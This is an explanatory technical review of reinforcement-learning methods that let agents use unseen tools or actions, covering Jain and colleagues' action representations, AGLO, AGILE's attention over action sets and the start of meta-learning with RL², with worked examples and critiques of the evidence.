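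Several experiments tested the encoder separately. In a plot of its representations of unseen tools, tools of the same kind formed clusters. The plot was less orderly when an ordinary variational autoencoder encoded the recordings and each tool's vectors were then averaged. Policies that used these averages scored lower on both training and unseen actions. Jain and colleagues also trained an encoder on the test tools themselves, which gives it an unfair advantage, but the policy's performance hardly changed. Most of the loss on unseen tools must therefore arise in the policy, at least when the new tools are variants of familiar kinds.

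Policies performed about as well when the encoder worked from small grey-scale videos of the ball instead of its coordinates. In the grid test, the learned vectors were about as good as a perfect hand-written description, which lists the five moves of each skill. In shape stacking, they were better than hand-written descriptions because geometry is hard to specify in a few numbers.

### Scoring tools one at a time

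The policy starts with a network $f_\omega$ that condenses the current screen images into a vector. The utility function $f_\nu$ combines this vector with the representation $c_i$ of each available tool and returns the tool's utility $u_i$. A softmax then turns the utilities into probabilities:

$$u_i = f_\nu\big(c_i, f_\omega(s)\big), \qquad \pi(a_i \mid s, \mathcal{A}) = \frac{e^{u_i}}{e^{u_1} + e^{u_2} + \dots + e^{u_k}}$$

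Here $k$ is the number of tools in the action set $\mathcal{A}$.

Suppose the red ball lies to the left of its goal and the agent can choose a trampoline, a ramp or a bucket, with utilities of 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials of these utilities are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the agent chooses the trampoline with probability 7.39/11.11, or about 67 per cent. Now an engineer adds a fan that was not available in training. The encoder turns the fan's recordings into a vector, and the utility function returns 3, perhaps because the vector resembles those of cannons that pushed balls to the right. The exponential of 3 is 20.09, which raises the total to 31.19.

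| Tool | Utility | $e^{\text{utility}}$ | Probability without the fan | Probability with the fan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trampoline | 2 | 7.39 | 66.5% | 23.7% |
| Ramp | 1 | 2.72 | 24.5% | 8.7% |
| Bucket | 0 | 1.00 | 9.0% | 3.2% |
| Fan (unseen) | 3 | 20.09 | – | 64.4% |

The fan takes about 64 per cent of the probability, although no weight has changed.

The same arithmetic applies when the score is wrong. In one failure that Jain and colleagues show, the representation of a conveyor belt had the wrong direction. If the fan in the example blew left and the encoder missed this, the utility function might still return 3, and the agent would place the fan in 64 per cent of cases and drive the ball away from the goal. The policy has no separate measure of how unfamiliar a tool is, so it cannot give less weight to the score of an unseen tool.

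After the fan is added, the trampoline is still 2.72 times as likely to be chosen as the ramp. The policy scores each tool separately, so adding a new tool cannot raise an old tool's score.

A second network chooses where to place the tool. In the standard version, it receives only the encoded screen images, so it outputs the same range of positions for a fan as for a trampoline. A version that also received the selected tool had almost the same success rate. The training algorithm is proximal policy optimization, a policy gradient method that limits how far each update can change the policy.

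### Three guards against overfitting

The utility function can accept any vector, but its scores may be inaccurate for vectors unlike those it trained on. Reinforcement learning makes this more likely because the agent produces its own training data. If it finds early on that a few tools work well, it uses them most of the time, so they make up most of the data. The utility function then learns to recognise those tools but learns little about what makes a tool useful. In supervised learning the data do not shift in this way, and theory predicts good generalization if the training examples are independent draws from one distribution. Jain and colleagues added three measures to bring policy training closer to that condition.

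First, each training episode offers only a random sample of the training tools. In CREATE, the sample contains 50 of roughly 1,050 tools, so any particular tool is missing from about 95 per cent of episodes. The agent therefore cannot rely on particular tools and has to choose well from whatever set it receives. When Jain and colleagues instead made the whole training set available in every episode, agents did better on the training tools, since a fixed set is easier to learn, but generalized poorly to unseen tools in every task.

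The second measure rewards variety. The entropy of a policy, $\mathcal{H} = -\sum_i \pi(a_i)\ln \pi(a_i)$, is 0 when it always chooses the same action and highest when it chooses all actions equally often. The three tools in the example have an entropy of 0.83 before the fan arrives, compared with a maximum of ln 3, or 1.10. The training objective adds this quantity to the reward with a weight β:

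$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{A} \subset \mathbb{A},\; a \sim \pi_\theta}\left[R(s) + \beta\, \mathcal{H}[\pi_\theta(a \mid s, \mathcal{A})]\right]$$

In CREATE, the entropy bonus has a weight β of 0.005. With 50 tools, entropy is at most 3.91, so the bonus is at most about 0.02 per step, compared with a reward of 10 for reaching the goal. The bonus matters mainly when several tools are about equally good, and it keeps the agent from settling on one. Agents without it usually did worse on both training and unseen actions, which Jain and colleagues attribute to poorer exploration. In the recommender, the agent without the bonus scored well in training by relying on certain products, but its generalization gap was larger.

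The third measure is to keep the version of the policy that does best on the validation actions. Jain and colleagues did not run an experiment without this step, but their learning curves suggest why it is needed. For some agents that lacked one of the other two measures, performance on validation actions fell while performance on training actions rose, so the final version was not the best one for unseen actions. The researchers also used validation results to choose β and the number of tools per episode.

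This selection step makes the test somewhat easier than the word "unseen" implies. Jain and colleagues split one pool of held-out tools at random into validation and test sets, so they chose the policy using tools closely related to the test tools, though not the test tools themselves. An engineer who does not know what kinds of tools the agent will get later cannot choose a policy this way.

### How the method compares with simpler ones

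Besides the ordinary autoencoder, Jain and colleagues compared their method with two others that use distances between representations to choose an unseen action. They ran the comparison on three CREATE puzzles (Push, Obstacle and Seesaw), shape stacking, the grid and the recommender, and averaged results over 5,000 episodes and five training runs (eight for the grid).

One alternative outputs a point in the space of representations and takes the nearest available action. This resembles Wolpertinger, but without a critic to compare several candidates. It performed worse on both training and unseen actions. Distance in this space reflects how similarly two tools deflect a test ball, which may have little to do with whether they solve the puzzle. The network has to learn to place its output closest to the right tool, which is harder than scoring the tools directly.

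The other alternative trains a conventional policy with one output per training tool. In the test, the policy picks a training tool, and the system replaces it with the most similar tool in the new set. This policy did very well in training, where its action set was fixed, and badly in the test. The replacement ignores the state, so the system makes the same substitution even when the difference between the two tools matters.

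The full method did better on unseen actions than all these alternatives in each of the six tasks. Jain and colleagues report strong results for both training and unseen tools on most, but not all, of the other nine CREATE puzzles.

The recommender illustrates a limit that a better policy could not remove. The probability that a simulated user clicks on product $i$ is

$$p = f(c_i \cdot v + \mu_i)$$

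where $v$ is a vector that describes the user, $c_i$ is the product's representation, $f$ is an increasing function, and $\mu_i$ is a constant for the product that the agent never receives. Two products with almost the same representation can therefore differ in popularity. An agent with a fixed catalogue could learn this from past clicks, but a zero-shot agent has no clicks for a new product. When Jain and colleagues added $\mu_i$ to the representation, all the methods improved on both training and unseen products. A real shop does not have access to such a number.

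### How different can a new tool be?

In the more drastic of their two experiments, Jain and colleagues used some kinds of tools only for training and others only for validation and testing. The training tools included ramps, trampolines, balls, see-saws, cannons and buckets, and the test tools were fans, conveyor belts, funnels, levers and triangles.

The generalization gap grew, but the agent still solved the three puzzles at what Jain and colleagues call a reasonable rate. This is possible because recordings of a fan and of a cannon are both paths of a ball, and the same encoder places them in the same space. If a fan pushes the ball much as some training tool did, the policy can use what it learned about that tool. However, validation also used fans and conveyor belts, so the researchers could select the version of the policy that handled such tools best.

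The same experiment in shape stacking gave poor results. The agent trained with domes, rectangles, capsules, triangles, arches and spheres and then had to build with cylinders, cubes, cones, tetrahedrons and angled blocks. Jain and colleagues suggest that the agent had trained with too few kinds of shapes. The recordings may also have contributed. A tool's recordings show its effect on a ball, but a shape's recordings are only pictures of it, so the policy must infer from the shapes it has handled whether a block will stay upright when something lands on it. No experiment separates the two explanations.

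In the other study, they gradually increased the difference between training and test tools. They generated 7,566 tools at intervals of three degrees, trained a policy on 762 of them and drew the test tools from the rest according to three measures of difficulty: the smallest angle between a test tool and any training tool, the smallest distance between their representations, and the percentage of unseen tools in a mixed set. Success fell gradually as each measure rose.

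The encoder in this study had trained on all 7,566 tools, including the test tools, so the decline comes only from the policy. The range was also limited, since the hardest setting for angles was 15 degrees, the difference between a ramp at 30 degrees and one at 45. The main experiments used this setting and action sets made up entirely of unseen tools. A gradual decline over such a range is weak evidence about performance with very different tools, and the stacking result is a reason not to extend the trend.

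Jain and colleagues describe failures with different causes. In CREATE, the agent sometimes picked a suitable tool but placed it slightly off target. In other cases the representation was at fault, as with the conveyor belt, and they expect that more recordings would help. In shape stacking, the agent sometimes began with a tall but unstable block, such as a pyramid, which left it nothing firm to build on. This is a planning failure, not a recognition failure, because the pictures of the pyramid contain all the necessary information.

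### Zero-shot use against retraining

In Push, both a conventional network and Jain and colleagues' own architecture needed about three million steps of training from scratch to match the zero-shot result, so the advantage comes from the earlier training, not from the network design alone. Replacing only the final layer of a trained network was also slow, because the new layer contains no information about how the new tools relate to the old ones. The other five tasks showed the same pattern.

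The three million steps include only training after the new tools arrive. The zero-shot policy had already trained for up to 60 million steps on other tools, so if the tools will change only once, training from scratch on the new set takes fewer steps in total. The zero-shot policy starts to save steps overall after about 20 changes. The true number may be lower, because Jain and colleagues made training long enough for even the slowest method to finish learning. The zero-shot policy also improved further when they continued to train it on the new tools, so using it without that training gives up some performance.

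In a simulator, the time saved is modest. One CREATE run took about 25 hours on a workstation, so three million steps at the same speed would take a little over an hour. The saving is much larger for a physical robot. At one step per second, three million steps would take 35 days, while launching a ball 1,024 times at each of 50 new tools would take 14 hours at one launch per second.

In all these experiments, the designers made the recordings for both training and new tools and gave them to the agent, which never decided which tool to examine or what to try with it. The designers also chose a test that suits the task, since the puzzles are about deflecting balls and the recordings show balls being deflected. If a tool had a property that ball launches could not reveal, such as breaking after its third use, the representation would not include it and the policy would overrate the tool. Jain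 and colleagues justify supplying the recordings by arguing that the way to collect them differs between domains, and they suggest future work on agents that gather useful recordings for themselves in the physical world.

The results date from 2020 and come entirely from simulation, with small networks whose hidden layers mostly had 64 units. They show that a policy with frozen weights can use a tool it never trained with if the tool's effects have been recorded and resemble effects the policy has learned to exploit. Jain's 2024 thesis presents the 2020 method as one part of a larger programme, alongside a later system for tools that are useful only in combination. If an agent has a hammer but no nails, for example, scoring the hammer on its own is misleading, however accurate its recordings are. The agent also still depends on someone able and willing to make the thousand recordings it needs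 for every new tool.

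## How much an agent must be shown of a new tool

Alchihabi, Zhang and Guo (2025) tried to use far fewer recordings in *Zero-Shot Action Generalization with Limited Observations*. As in the 2020 method, their system, AGLO (Action Generalization from Limited Observations), uses an encoder to turn a tool's recordings into a representation and a utility function to score each available tool. But it receives only five, seven or nine recordings per tool.

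The size of this cut is unclear. Alchihabi and colleagues describe these numbers as 10, 15 and 20 per cent of what earlier work used, which implies that earlier work used 45 to 50 recordings per tool. The settings that Jain and colleagues list for their own experiments give 1,024 recordings per tool, which would make five recordings about half of one per cent. Either way, the saving matters for a physical robot. At one launch per second, five launches at each of 50 new tools take about four minutes, while 1,024 launches at each take about 14 hours.

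A few launches can easily fail to show what matters about a tool. If only a quarter of the launches at a cannon send the ball into the barrel and the rest bounce it off the casing, the chance that none of the recordings includes a shot is 24 per cent with five launches, 13 per cent with seven, 8 per cent with nine and practically zero with 45.

In AGLO's experiments, the training tools have as few recordings as the new ones, so scarcity also affects the encoder's training. An engineer might well have thousands of recordings of old tools and only five of a new one, which would be an easier problem that these experiments do not cover.

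### Borrowing from similar recordings

AGLO's encoder uses recordings of other tools to fill such gaps. It turns each recording into a vector and links two recordings in a graph if their similarity exceeds 0.95. Two graph convolution layers then combine each vector with those of its neighbours and apply learned weights. For example, a recording in which a ball only clips the end of a ramp can gain information from a recording of a similar bounce off another ramp.

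The links could also blur the differences between tools. A ball that misses its tool flies the same way whatever the tool is, so the graph may connect recordings of tools that have nothing else in common. Two additional losses push in the other direction. For the classification loss, a small network has to identify which training tool a recording belongs to. The contrastive loss compares a recording with another one of the same tool and with five recordings of other tools. In its usual form it is

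$$\ell = -\ln \frac{e^{s_+/\kappa}}{e^{s_+/\kappa} + \sum_{k=1}^{5} e^{s_k/\kappa}}$$

where $s_+$ is the similarity to the recording of the same tool, $s_1$ to $s_5$ are the similarities to the others, and κ is a constant that Alchihabi and colleagues set to 0.5. If all six similarities are 0.9, the loss is ln 6, or 1.79. If the five others drop to 0.1, the loss falls to 0.70. Training therefore draws recordings of one tool together and pushes those of different tools apart.

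The updated vectors go into the hierarchical autoencoder from the 2020 work, and all the parts train together without rewards. The classification loss has a weight of 0.001 and the contrastive loss 0.1, so reconstructing the ball's path remains the main objective.

The autoencoder outputs a bell-shaped distribution for each tool. Jain and colleagues kept only its mean. AGLO draws a new sample from the distribution during policy training, so the utility function receives a slightly different vector for the same tool each time.

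### Synthetic actions

AGLO also gives every training tool a second, synthetic representation. For tool $i$, it picks another available tool $j$ at random and mixes their distributions:

$$\mu_{\text{syn}} = \lambda\mu_i + (1-\lambda)\mu_j$$

$$\sigma^2_{\text{syn}} = \lambda(1-\lambda)\,d^2 + (1-\lambda)\,\sigma_j^2 + \lambda\,\sigma_i^2$$

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of each of the 128 numbers in a representation, $d$ is the difference between the two tools' means, and λ is a random mixing weight between 0 and 1. The formulas give the mean and variance of a number that comes from tool $i$ with probability λ and from tool $j$ otherwise.

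Suppose the first number has a mean of 1 for a trampoline and 3 for a ramp, both with a variance of 0.04, and λ is 0.75. The synthetic mean is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 3 = 1.5. The variance is 0.1875 × 4 + 0.04 = 0.79, almost 20 times that of either tool. Nearly all of it comes from the first term, which grows with the distance between the two tools. About a third of the samples fall outside the range 1 to 3, so the method covers a wide region around the training tools as well as the line between them.

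Alchihabi and colleagues draw λ from a Beta(0.4, 0.4) distribution, in which nearly half of the values lie within 0.1 of either 0 or 1. The distribution is symmetric, so half of the time the trampoline's synthetic version is more like the other tool than like a trampoline.

The simulator contains no tool that matches the synthetic vector. If the agent picks the trampoline because its synthetic version scored well, it places an ordinary trampoline and earns whatever reward follows. The policy adds the exponentials of the two scores:

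$$\pi(a_i \mid s, \mathcal{A}) = \frac{e^{u_i} + e^{u_i'}}{\sum_{j}\left(e^{u_j} + e^{u_j'}\right)}$$

where $u_i$ is the utility of the tool's own representation and $u_i'$ that of the synthetic one. Take the trampoline, ramp and bucket from the previous section, with utilities of 2, 1 and 0, and suppose their synthetic versions score 1, 1.5 and 1. The probabilities change from 66.5, 24.5 and 9.0 per cent to 48.1, 34.2 and 17.7 per cent. In this example the agent tries the ramp and the bucket more often, much as it would with a larger entropy bonus.

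### Results on three puzzles

Alchihabi and colleagues tested AGLO on three of the 12 CREATE puzzles, Push, Navigate and Obstacle. They compared it with the 2020 method and its variant with an ordinary, flat autoencoder, giving all three the same number of recordings. They trained each policy three times and ran 200 test episodes per run, with action sets drawn from the unseen tools.

They measured two kinds of success. A goal hit means that the ball reached the goal. A target hit means only that the ball moved. The table gives goal hits, with target hits in brackets:

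| Puzzle | Recordings per tool | Flat autoencoder | 2020 method | AGLO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 5 | 5% (25%) | 3% (15%) | 23% (48%) |
| Push | 7 | 3% (15%) | 3% (21%) | 20% (46%) |
| Push | 9 | 6% (30%) | 5% (25%) | 21% (47%) |
| Navigate | 5 | 0% (1%) | 2% (17%) | 13% (49%) |
| Navigate | 7 | 1% (2%) | 1% (2%) | 11% (44%) |
| Navigate | 9 | 1% (8%) | 0% (1%) | 16% (50%) |
| Obstacle | 5 | 0% (2%) | 0% (1%) | 0% (37%) |
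| Obstacle | 7 | 0% (1%) | 1% (1%) | 7% (34%) |
| Obstacle | 9 | 0% (8%) | 0% (1%) | 8% (33%) |

AGLO had the most target hits in every row and the most goal hits in every row but one. It still failed Push in more than three-quarters of episodes. On Obstacle with five recordings, it moved the ball in 37 per cent of episodes but never got it to the goal.

Alchihabi and colleagues also report the average reward, which rose from 0.80 for the flat autoencoder to 2.79 for AGLO on Push with five recordings. This adds little evidence beyond the hit rates. In the 2020 version of CREATE, a goal earns 10 points and, in some puzzles, moving the ball earns 1. AGLO's hit rates on Push therefore give 0.23 × 10 + 0.48 × 1 = 2.78, almost exactly the reported reward. On Obstacle the same sum falls about 2 points per episode short of the reported reward, and the difference probably comes from subgoals. This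 would explain how AGLO earned 2.49 points there without ever reaching the goal.

Increasing the number of recordings from five to nine made little difference to AGLO's results on Push or Navigate, which rose and fell without a clear trend. On Obstacle, the increase from five to seven may have mattered. The 2020 method hit the target less often on Navigate with nine recordings (1 per cent) than with five (17 per cent). A lack of recordings cannot explain that drop, so differences between training runs probably account for much of the variation.

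Alchihabi and colleagues' comparison includes no runs with 45 or 1,024 recordings. The table therefore shows which method performs best with very few recordings, but not how much performance each method loses by having so few. Jain and colleagues' earlier results do not fill this gap, because they give success rates in charts, not as numbers.

### Where the gain comes from

To find out which parts of AGLO matter, Alchihabi and colleagues removed them one or two at a time and trained again on Push with five recordings:

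| Version of AGLO | Goal hits | Target hits | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 23% | 48% | 2.79 |
| Without one of the two extra losses | 19% or 21% | 46% or 48% | 2.37 or 2.53 |
| Without synthetic actions | 7% | 27% | 1.03 |
| Without synthetic actions and one loss | 6% or 7% | 21% or 26% | 0.82 or 0.98 |

Without synthetic actions, AGLO's goal hits fall from 23 to 7 per cent, only slightly better than the flat autoencoder's 5 per cent, even though this version still has the graph and both losses. Most of AGLO's advantage therefore comes from training the policy on a wider spread of representations, and little from extracting more information from each recording. This fits Jain and colleagues' finding that training the encoder on the test tools barely helped the policy.

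It is less clear why the synthetic actions help. They may teach the utility function to give sensible scores to vectors that match no training tool. They may also make the agent explore more, as in the example with the trampoline, ramp and bucket. The learning curves somewhat support the exploration explanation, because AGLO kept improving on both training and unseen tools, while the other two methods settled on poor policies or became unstable. If an agent does badly even with its training tools, poor generalization cannot be the only cause. Comparing the synthetic actions with a larger entropy bonus, or with random noise added to the representations, would help separate the explanations.

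The experiments also don't test the unmodified 2020 encoder with synthetic actions, which would be easy to try. If that combination scored close to 23 per cent, the graph and the extra losses would be largely unnecessary. If synthetic actions also improved a policy trained with 1,024 recordings per tool, they would help against overfitting in general, not only when data is scarce.

### How strong the evidence is

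On Push, AGLO beats the other methods by 15 percentage points or more, a gap too large to be explained by which test episodes came up. With three runs of 200 episodes and a success rate of 23 per cent, the standard error from episodes alone is about 1.7 points. The differences between AGLO's results on Push with five, seven and nine recordings are small enough to be chance.

Variation between training runs is harder to judge because the published standard deviations have no clear unit. For AGLO's 48 per cent target-hit rate, the standard deviation is given as 0.1. This cannot be in percentage points, because with 200 episodes per run the smallest possible non-zero value is about 0.24 points. It cannot be a fraction of all episodes either, because the same column gives 0.8 for a method that averaged 15 per cent, and no three success rates with that average could vary so much. The three runs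 also repeat only the policy's training, so they may not show how much the results depend on which five recordings a tool got.

Alchihabi and colleagues also ran the competing methods themselves, possibly with unsuitable settings. Jain and colleagues found that the weight of the entropy bonus needed careful tuning, and they searched for the best value separately for each method and environment. AGLO's policy uses 0.005, the weight Jain and colleagues chose for CREATE with a far larger set of recordings. If the competing methods also used 0.005, a larger weight might have kept them from settling on poor policies so early.

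All three puzzles come from one simulator and use the 2020 split of tools, whose main version tests new variants of familiar kinds. The AGLO results therefore do not show that five recordings are enough for a tool unlike any in training. The graph would have few similar recordings to link such a tool to.

No independent group appears to have reproduced these results, although the public CREATE code from Jain and colleagues would make it easy to try.

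### Descriptions without recordings

Two other systems from 2025 do not need anyone to supply recordings, but neither was compared with AGLO or tested on its puzzles. Pan and colleagues' agent records its own transitions but, unlike AGLO, then needs further training.

*Expanding the Action Space of LLMs to Reason Beyond Language* (2025) adds actions such as a calculator to a language model, a network that produces text by choosing one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model's output layer has a group of weights for every token, much as a DQN has one for every action. The method gives the new action its own weights and sets them so that the model is about as likely to choose the action as it would be to write the action's description at that point, rather than setting them at random. If the description is a single token, the method can copy that token's weights.

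Setting a new tool's initial weights from its description needs no recordings, because the model has already learned from text when the word "calculator" is appropriate. These weights are only a starting point for further training, and they are only as good as the description. In CREATE, for example, a conveyor belt that runs left and one that runs right would both be described as a "conveyor belt", so the agent would need a fuller description, or at least one recording of each, to tell them apart.

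## When the value of one action depends on which others are available

The 2020 utility function and AGLO both score each tool using only the state and that tool's representation. Such a policy can give a cannon a high score because it throws a ball far, even when no available tool can light its fuse. *Know Your Action Set* (Jain, Kosaka and colleagues, 2022) studies tasks in which an action's value depends on which other actions are available. Its opening example is a robot that has to hang a picture. Putting a nail on the wall is a good first move if the robot also has a hammer, but otherwise it should use something else, such as an adhesive hook.

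### A nail, a hook and a hammer

For example, suppose the robot can act only twice, the discount factor γ is 0.9, and the action set at first contains a nail and an adhesive hook. The hook holds the picture slightly crooked, for a reward of 0.6. A loose nail holds nothing and gets in the hook's way, so a robot that starts with the nail earns nothing. Then an engineer adds a hammer. The robot can now place the nail and hit it to hang the picture straight, which earns a reward of 1 at the second step, so starting with the nail is worth 0.9.

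| First action | Best return without the hammer | Best return with the hammer |
|---|---|---|
| Nail | 0 | 0.90 |
| Hook | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Hammer | – | 0.54 (hook second) |

The hammer can't hang anything by itself, but adding it changes which of the two old actions is better. The robot should now start with the nail, which was useless before, and leave the hook in the box.

A policy that scores actions separately cannot make this switch. The wall looks the same with or without the hammer, so neither the nail's score nor the hook's score changes, and the robot always prefers the same one. If the hammer is available in half of the episodes, a robot that always starts with the hook earns 0.6 on average, and one that always starts with the nail earns 0.45. A robot that takes into account whether the hammer is available earns 0.75.

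In Markov decision process terms, the wall alone is no longer a complete state, because the best action also depends on which tools are in the toolbox. Jain and colleagues therefore add the representations of all available actions to the state.

This addition matters because their action sets last for a whole episode. In *Planning and Learning with Stochastic Action Sets*, Boutilier, Cohen and colleagues (2018) studied the case in which the set of available actions is random, and showed that Q-learning with sampled action sets is sound. If someone refilled a robot's toolbox at random before every step, the tools in it now would not help predict which tools would be there at the next step. A nail would have the same value whatever else was in the box, and one score per action would be enough. When the toolbox stays the same, the robot can still use a hammer later, so the nail's value depends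 on whether the box contains one.

### How attention connects the actions

Jain and colleagues' architecture, AGILE (Action Graph for Interdependence Learning), adds a stage before the utility function. It joins each available action's representation to the encoded state and uses the resulting vector as a node in a graph that connects every pair of actions. Including the state lets the relations between actions change with the situation. For example, a screwdriver may be the right tool for a screw in furniture, and a drill for a screw in a wall.

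A graph attention network then updates the nodes. It replaces each node's vector with a weighted average over all nodes, and it calculates the weights from the vectors themselves. In the standard form of such a network, this is

$$e_{ij} = \mathrm{LeakyReLU}\left(\mathbf{a}^\top [W h_i \,\Vert\, W h_j]\right), \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{e_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{e_{ik}}}, \qquad h_i' = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} W h_j$$

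Here $h_i$ is the vector of action $i$, the matrix $W$ and the vector $\mathbf{a}$ hold learned weights, and ∥ joins two vectors end to end. LeakyReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and shrinks negative ones. The number $\alpha_{ij}$ is the share of action $j$ in the new vector of action $i$.

If only the hook is available beside the nail and both of the nail's $e$ values are 0, the nail's new vector is half nail and half hook. If the hammer is then added with an $e$ value of 3, the exponentials are 1, 1 and 20.09, and the hammer's share is 20.09/22.09, or 91 per cent. The nail's vector now mostly carries information about the hammer, so the utility function can give the nail a high score that it would not give without the hammer.

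AGILE applies two such layers and adds a shortcut connection around the second, which Jain and colleagues found crucial for learning. The average of the updated vectors serves as a summary of the whole action set. The utility function then scores each action as

$$u_a = f_\nu\left(c^R_a,\; s,\; \bar c^R\right)$$

where $c^R_a$ is the action's updated vector, $s$ is the state and $\bar c^R$ is the summary. As before, a softmax can turn the scores into probabilities, or the agent can treat them as Q-values and take the highest. In CREATE, the network that chooses a tool's position also receives the summary, which the 2020 version did not have.

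Like the 2020 policy, AGILE accepts any number of actions in any order, because weighted and plain averages both work for any number of vectors. However, the number of connections grows with the square of the number of actions. Seven actions have 49 connections, counting each action's connection to itself, and 25 have 625. In one test, five actions were always available, so the connections among them were not needed to show which were present. Jain and colleagues removed these 20 connections, and learning became slightly faster and varied less between runs.

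Some of the tasks require a list of six products rather than a single action. There are about 28 million ordered lists of six from 20 candidates, so the agent builds the list one product at a time. It scores the 20 candidates, adds the best to the list, then scores the remaining 19 with the partial list as an extra input, and repeats this until the list has six products. This takes 105 scores and lets each choice depend on the earlier ones.

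### Four tests, one of them without unseen actions

| Test | Actions offered per episode | Actions in training | Actions in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lava grid | 7 | 9 skills | the same 9 skills |
| CREATE | 25 | 1,098 tools, 5 activators | 507 unseen tools, the same 5 activators |
| Simulated recommender | 20 | 250 products | 250 unseen products |
| Recommender from real click data | 20 | 57 items | 58 items, 28 of them unseen |

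Jain and colleagues compared AGILE with three main alternatives, using five training runs per method. The first is a conventional network that masks the outputs of unavailable actions. The second does the same but also receives a list of ones and zeros marking the available actions. The third is the 2020 policy.

### Known skills in varying combinations

The lava grid tests only new combinations of known actions. An agent has to cross two rivers of lava, one orange and one pink, to reach a goal. It always has the four moves and a left turn. Each episode adds two of four other skills: a right turn, a step forward, digging orange lava and digging pink lava, so there are only six possible action sets.

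An agent that enters lava must dig it away on the next step or die. It therefore has to enter the lava before it can use the digging skill, and any given digging skill is unavailable in half of the episodes. The safe route around the rivers takes longer, and the reward for reaching the goal falls with every step, from about 80 after 10 steps to about 50 after 25.

Every method reached the goal every time. The two methods that received no information about the action set, the plain masked network and the 2020 policy, always took the longer path, whereas AGILE took the shortcut when it had the right skill.

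This did not require attention between individual actions. Jain and colleagues also trained three reduced versions of AGILE, which gave the utility function a summary of the action set but kept each action's original representation. Each version computed the summary differently, and all three did about as well as the full system, so for a handful of skills it is enough to know which ones are present.

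### Unseen tools that need a familiar partner

The CREATE test adds a rule to the Push puzzle. Each tool now works only when it touches a particular activator, which may be fire, water, electricity, a magnet or a spring. A cannon needs fire, for instance, and a trampoline needs a spring. Balls pass straight through a tool that isn't touching its activator. Each episode offers 23 ordinary tools and two of the five activators, so any given tool can work in only 40 per cent of episodes.

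AGILE did best with both training and unseen tools, followed by the 2020 policy. The masked networks have no outputs for unseen tools, and they learned poorly even with the training tools because they treat all tools as unrelated. The 2020 policy probably did as well as it did because placed tools are visible on the screen. After placing a spring, it can see the spring and choose a trampoline, but it cannot check whether a trampoline is available before it uses the spring.

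Here the connections between individual actions did matter. A single summary has to describe every pairing of tools and activators, whereas AGILE gives each tool its own vector, which can mainly describe that tool's activator. Jain and colleagues report that AGILE outperformed the reduced versions by 30 to 50 per cent. This must be a relative gain, because the chart of success rates in Jain's thesis ends at about 40 per cent. Even AGILE therefore failed in most episodes after 100 million training steps.

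Two further experiments support this explanation. AGILE did worse in CREATE when the attention network received no information about the state, and also when a simpler graph network, which does not learn how much weight to give each connection, replaced attention. In one recorded puzzle, the agent first chose a spring while the network gave high weight to tools that a spring activates, then chose a trampoline while the network gave high weight to the spring. The weights look sensible in that puzzle, but a stronger check would be to remove the trampoline from the available tools and see whether the agent still starts with the spring.

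The results are also weaker evidence about unseen actions than the count of 507 new tools suggests, because the new tools are variants of the kinds in the 2020 collection and all five activators were available in training. An unseen cannon needs the same fire as the cannons the agent practised with, so the agent only has to recognise it as a cannon. No experiment added an unseen activator, which would be the equivalent of the hammer in the picture example. Each activator is represented by a code with a single 1 in a position reserved for it, so a sixth would need a new position with untrained weights, just as the grid robot's jump needed a new output.

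### Unseen products in a list

In the simulated recommender, users are more likely to click when the listed products belong to the same category but differ in subcategory, such as shirts in several colours. Most of the 20 candidates in an episode come from one category, and a good agent identifies it and fills the list from it. In one example from Jain and colleagues, AGILE took five of its six products from the most common category. The 2020 policy could not identify the most common category because no single product's representation contains this information.

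AGILE also had the best results with unseen products, but its lead over the reduced versions was only 5 to 20 per cent across the lava grid and the two recommenders. A summary is enough for counting categories, so the researchers made individual relations matter more in another version, where users clicked only if the list contained the right pairs of products. AGILE's lead over the reduced versions there was small but consistent.

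The recommender built from real data is closest to a shop's problem because its catalogue changed naturally. Jain and colleagues collected four weeks of records from an online campaign, trained the agents on the first two weeks and tested them on the last two. AGILE was again ahead, but by a smaller margin than in the simulation. Thirty of the 58 test items were also available in training, so the score mixes known and unseen actions and can't be used to measure the generalization gap for the unseen ones alone.

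No real customers responded to the agents' lists, either. Two models trained on the records, one for each period, predicted the clicks, and the model for the test period predicted held-out data poorly. The reward also included a bonus, calculated by formula, for lists with the preferred mix of categories. The result is therefore better evidence that AGILE can assemble such lists from a changing catalogue than that customers would click on them. Jain and colleagues' published code includes a script that generates artificial records in place of the real ones, so outsiders can run the method but cannot check this result.

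### When the other actions belong to other agents

The same dependence arises when several agents act at once. Suppose exactly two of five drones must climb to relay a signal. Whether one drone should climb depends on what the other four do. If the drones decide independently and all climb with the same probability, their chance of success is highest when that probability is 0.4, at about 35 per cent (10 × 0.4² × 0.6³). To do better, they need roles fixed in advance or some way to coordinate.

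*Action-Graph Policies* (Gupta, Hare and colleagues, 2026), the source of this example, uses a device similar to AGILE's. Its graph has a node for every action of every agent, and attention between the nodes produces a summary that each agent uses to choose its action. In coordination games where each agent saw only part of the situation, its agents succeeded in 80 to 95 per cent of cases, compared with 10 to 25 per cent for other methods. However, the agents must share information before each decision, which fully independent agents do not need to do. The method is designed for coordination among known actions, so the results support the use of attention between actions but do not show that it helps agents use unseen ones.

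### A cannon without fire

An action that is useless in one set can be valuable in another, as a nail is once a hammer is available. Whether an action is harmful can also depend on the set. In the CREATE test, a cannon and fire each do nothing alone, but together they launch a ball across the scene. Someone who tried each one separately would record two harmless tools. A finding that an action is harmless therefore applies only to the sets in which someone has tried it, which complicates any safety test that evaluates actions one at a time.

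Recordings have the same weakness. Jain and colleagues reused the tool representations from 2020, when a cannon fired without an activator, so the recordings showed what it could do. If they had recorded the cannon under the new rule without its activator, fire, every test ball would have passed through it. Its recordings would then have matched those of an inactive fan or trampoline, so no encoder could have distinguished the three.

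## Learning rules that work for any number and order of controls

Someone has to make recordings for every new tool, and the recordings can miss what matters, as in the example of the cannon without fire. An agent that tries an unfamiliar control and watches the result needs no recordings, but it must be able to learn from the result while its weights stay fixed. Meta-reinforcement learning teaches this by training an agent on many different tasks, so that it learns how to adapt to a new one.

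### A memory that does the learning

Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, trained a recurrent neural network, which uses a set of numbers called its hidden state as a memory from one step to the next. At each step the network receives the current state of its environment, its last action, the reward that followed and a flag that marks the end of an episode. It keeps its memory over several episodes of the same task and clears it only when the task changes.

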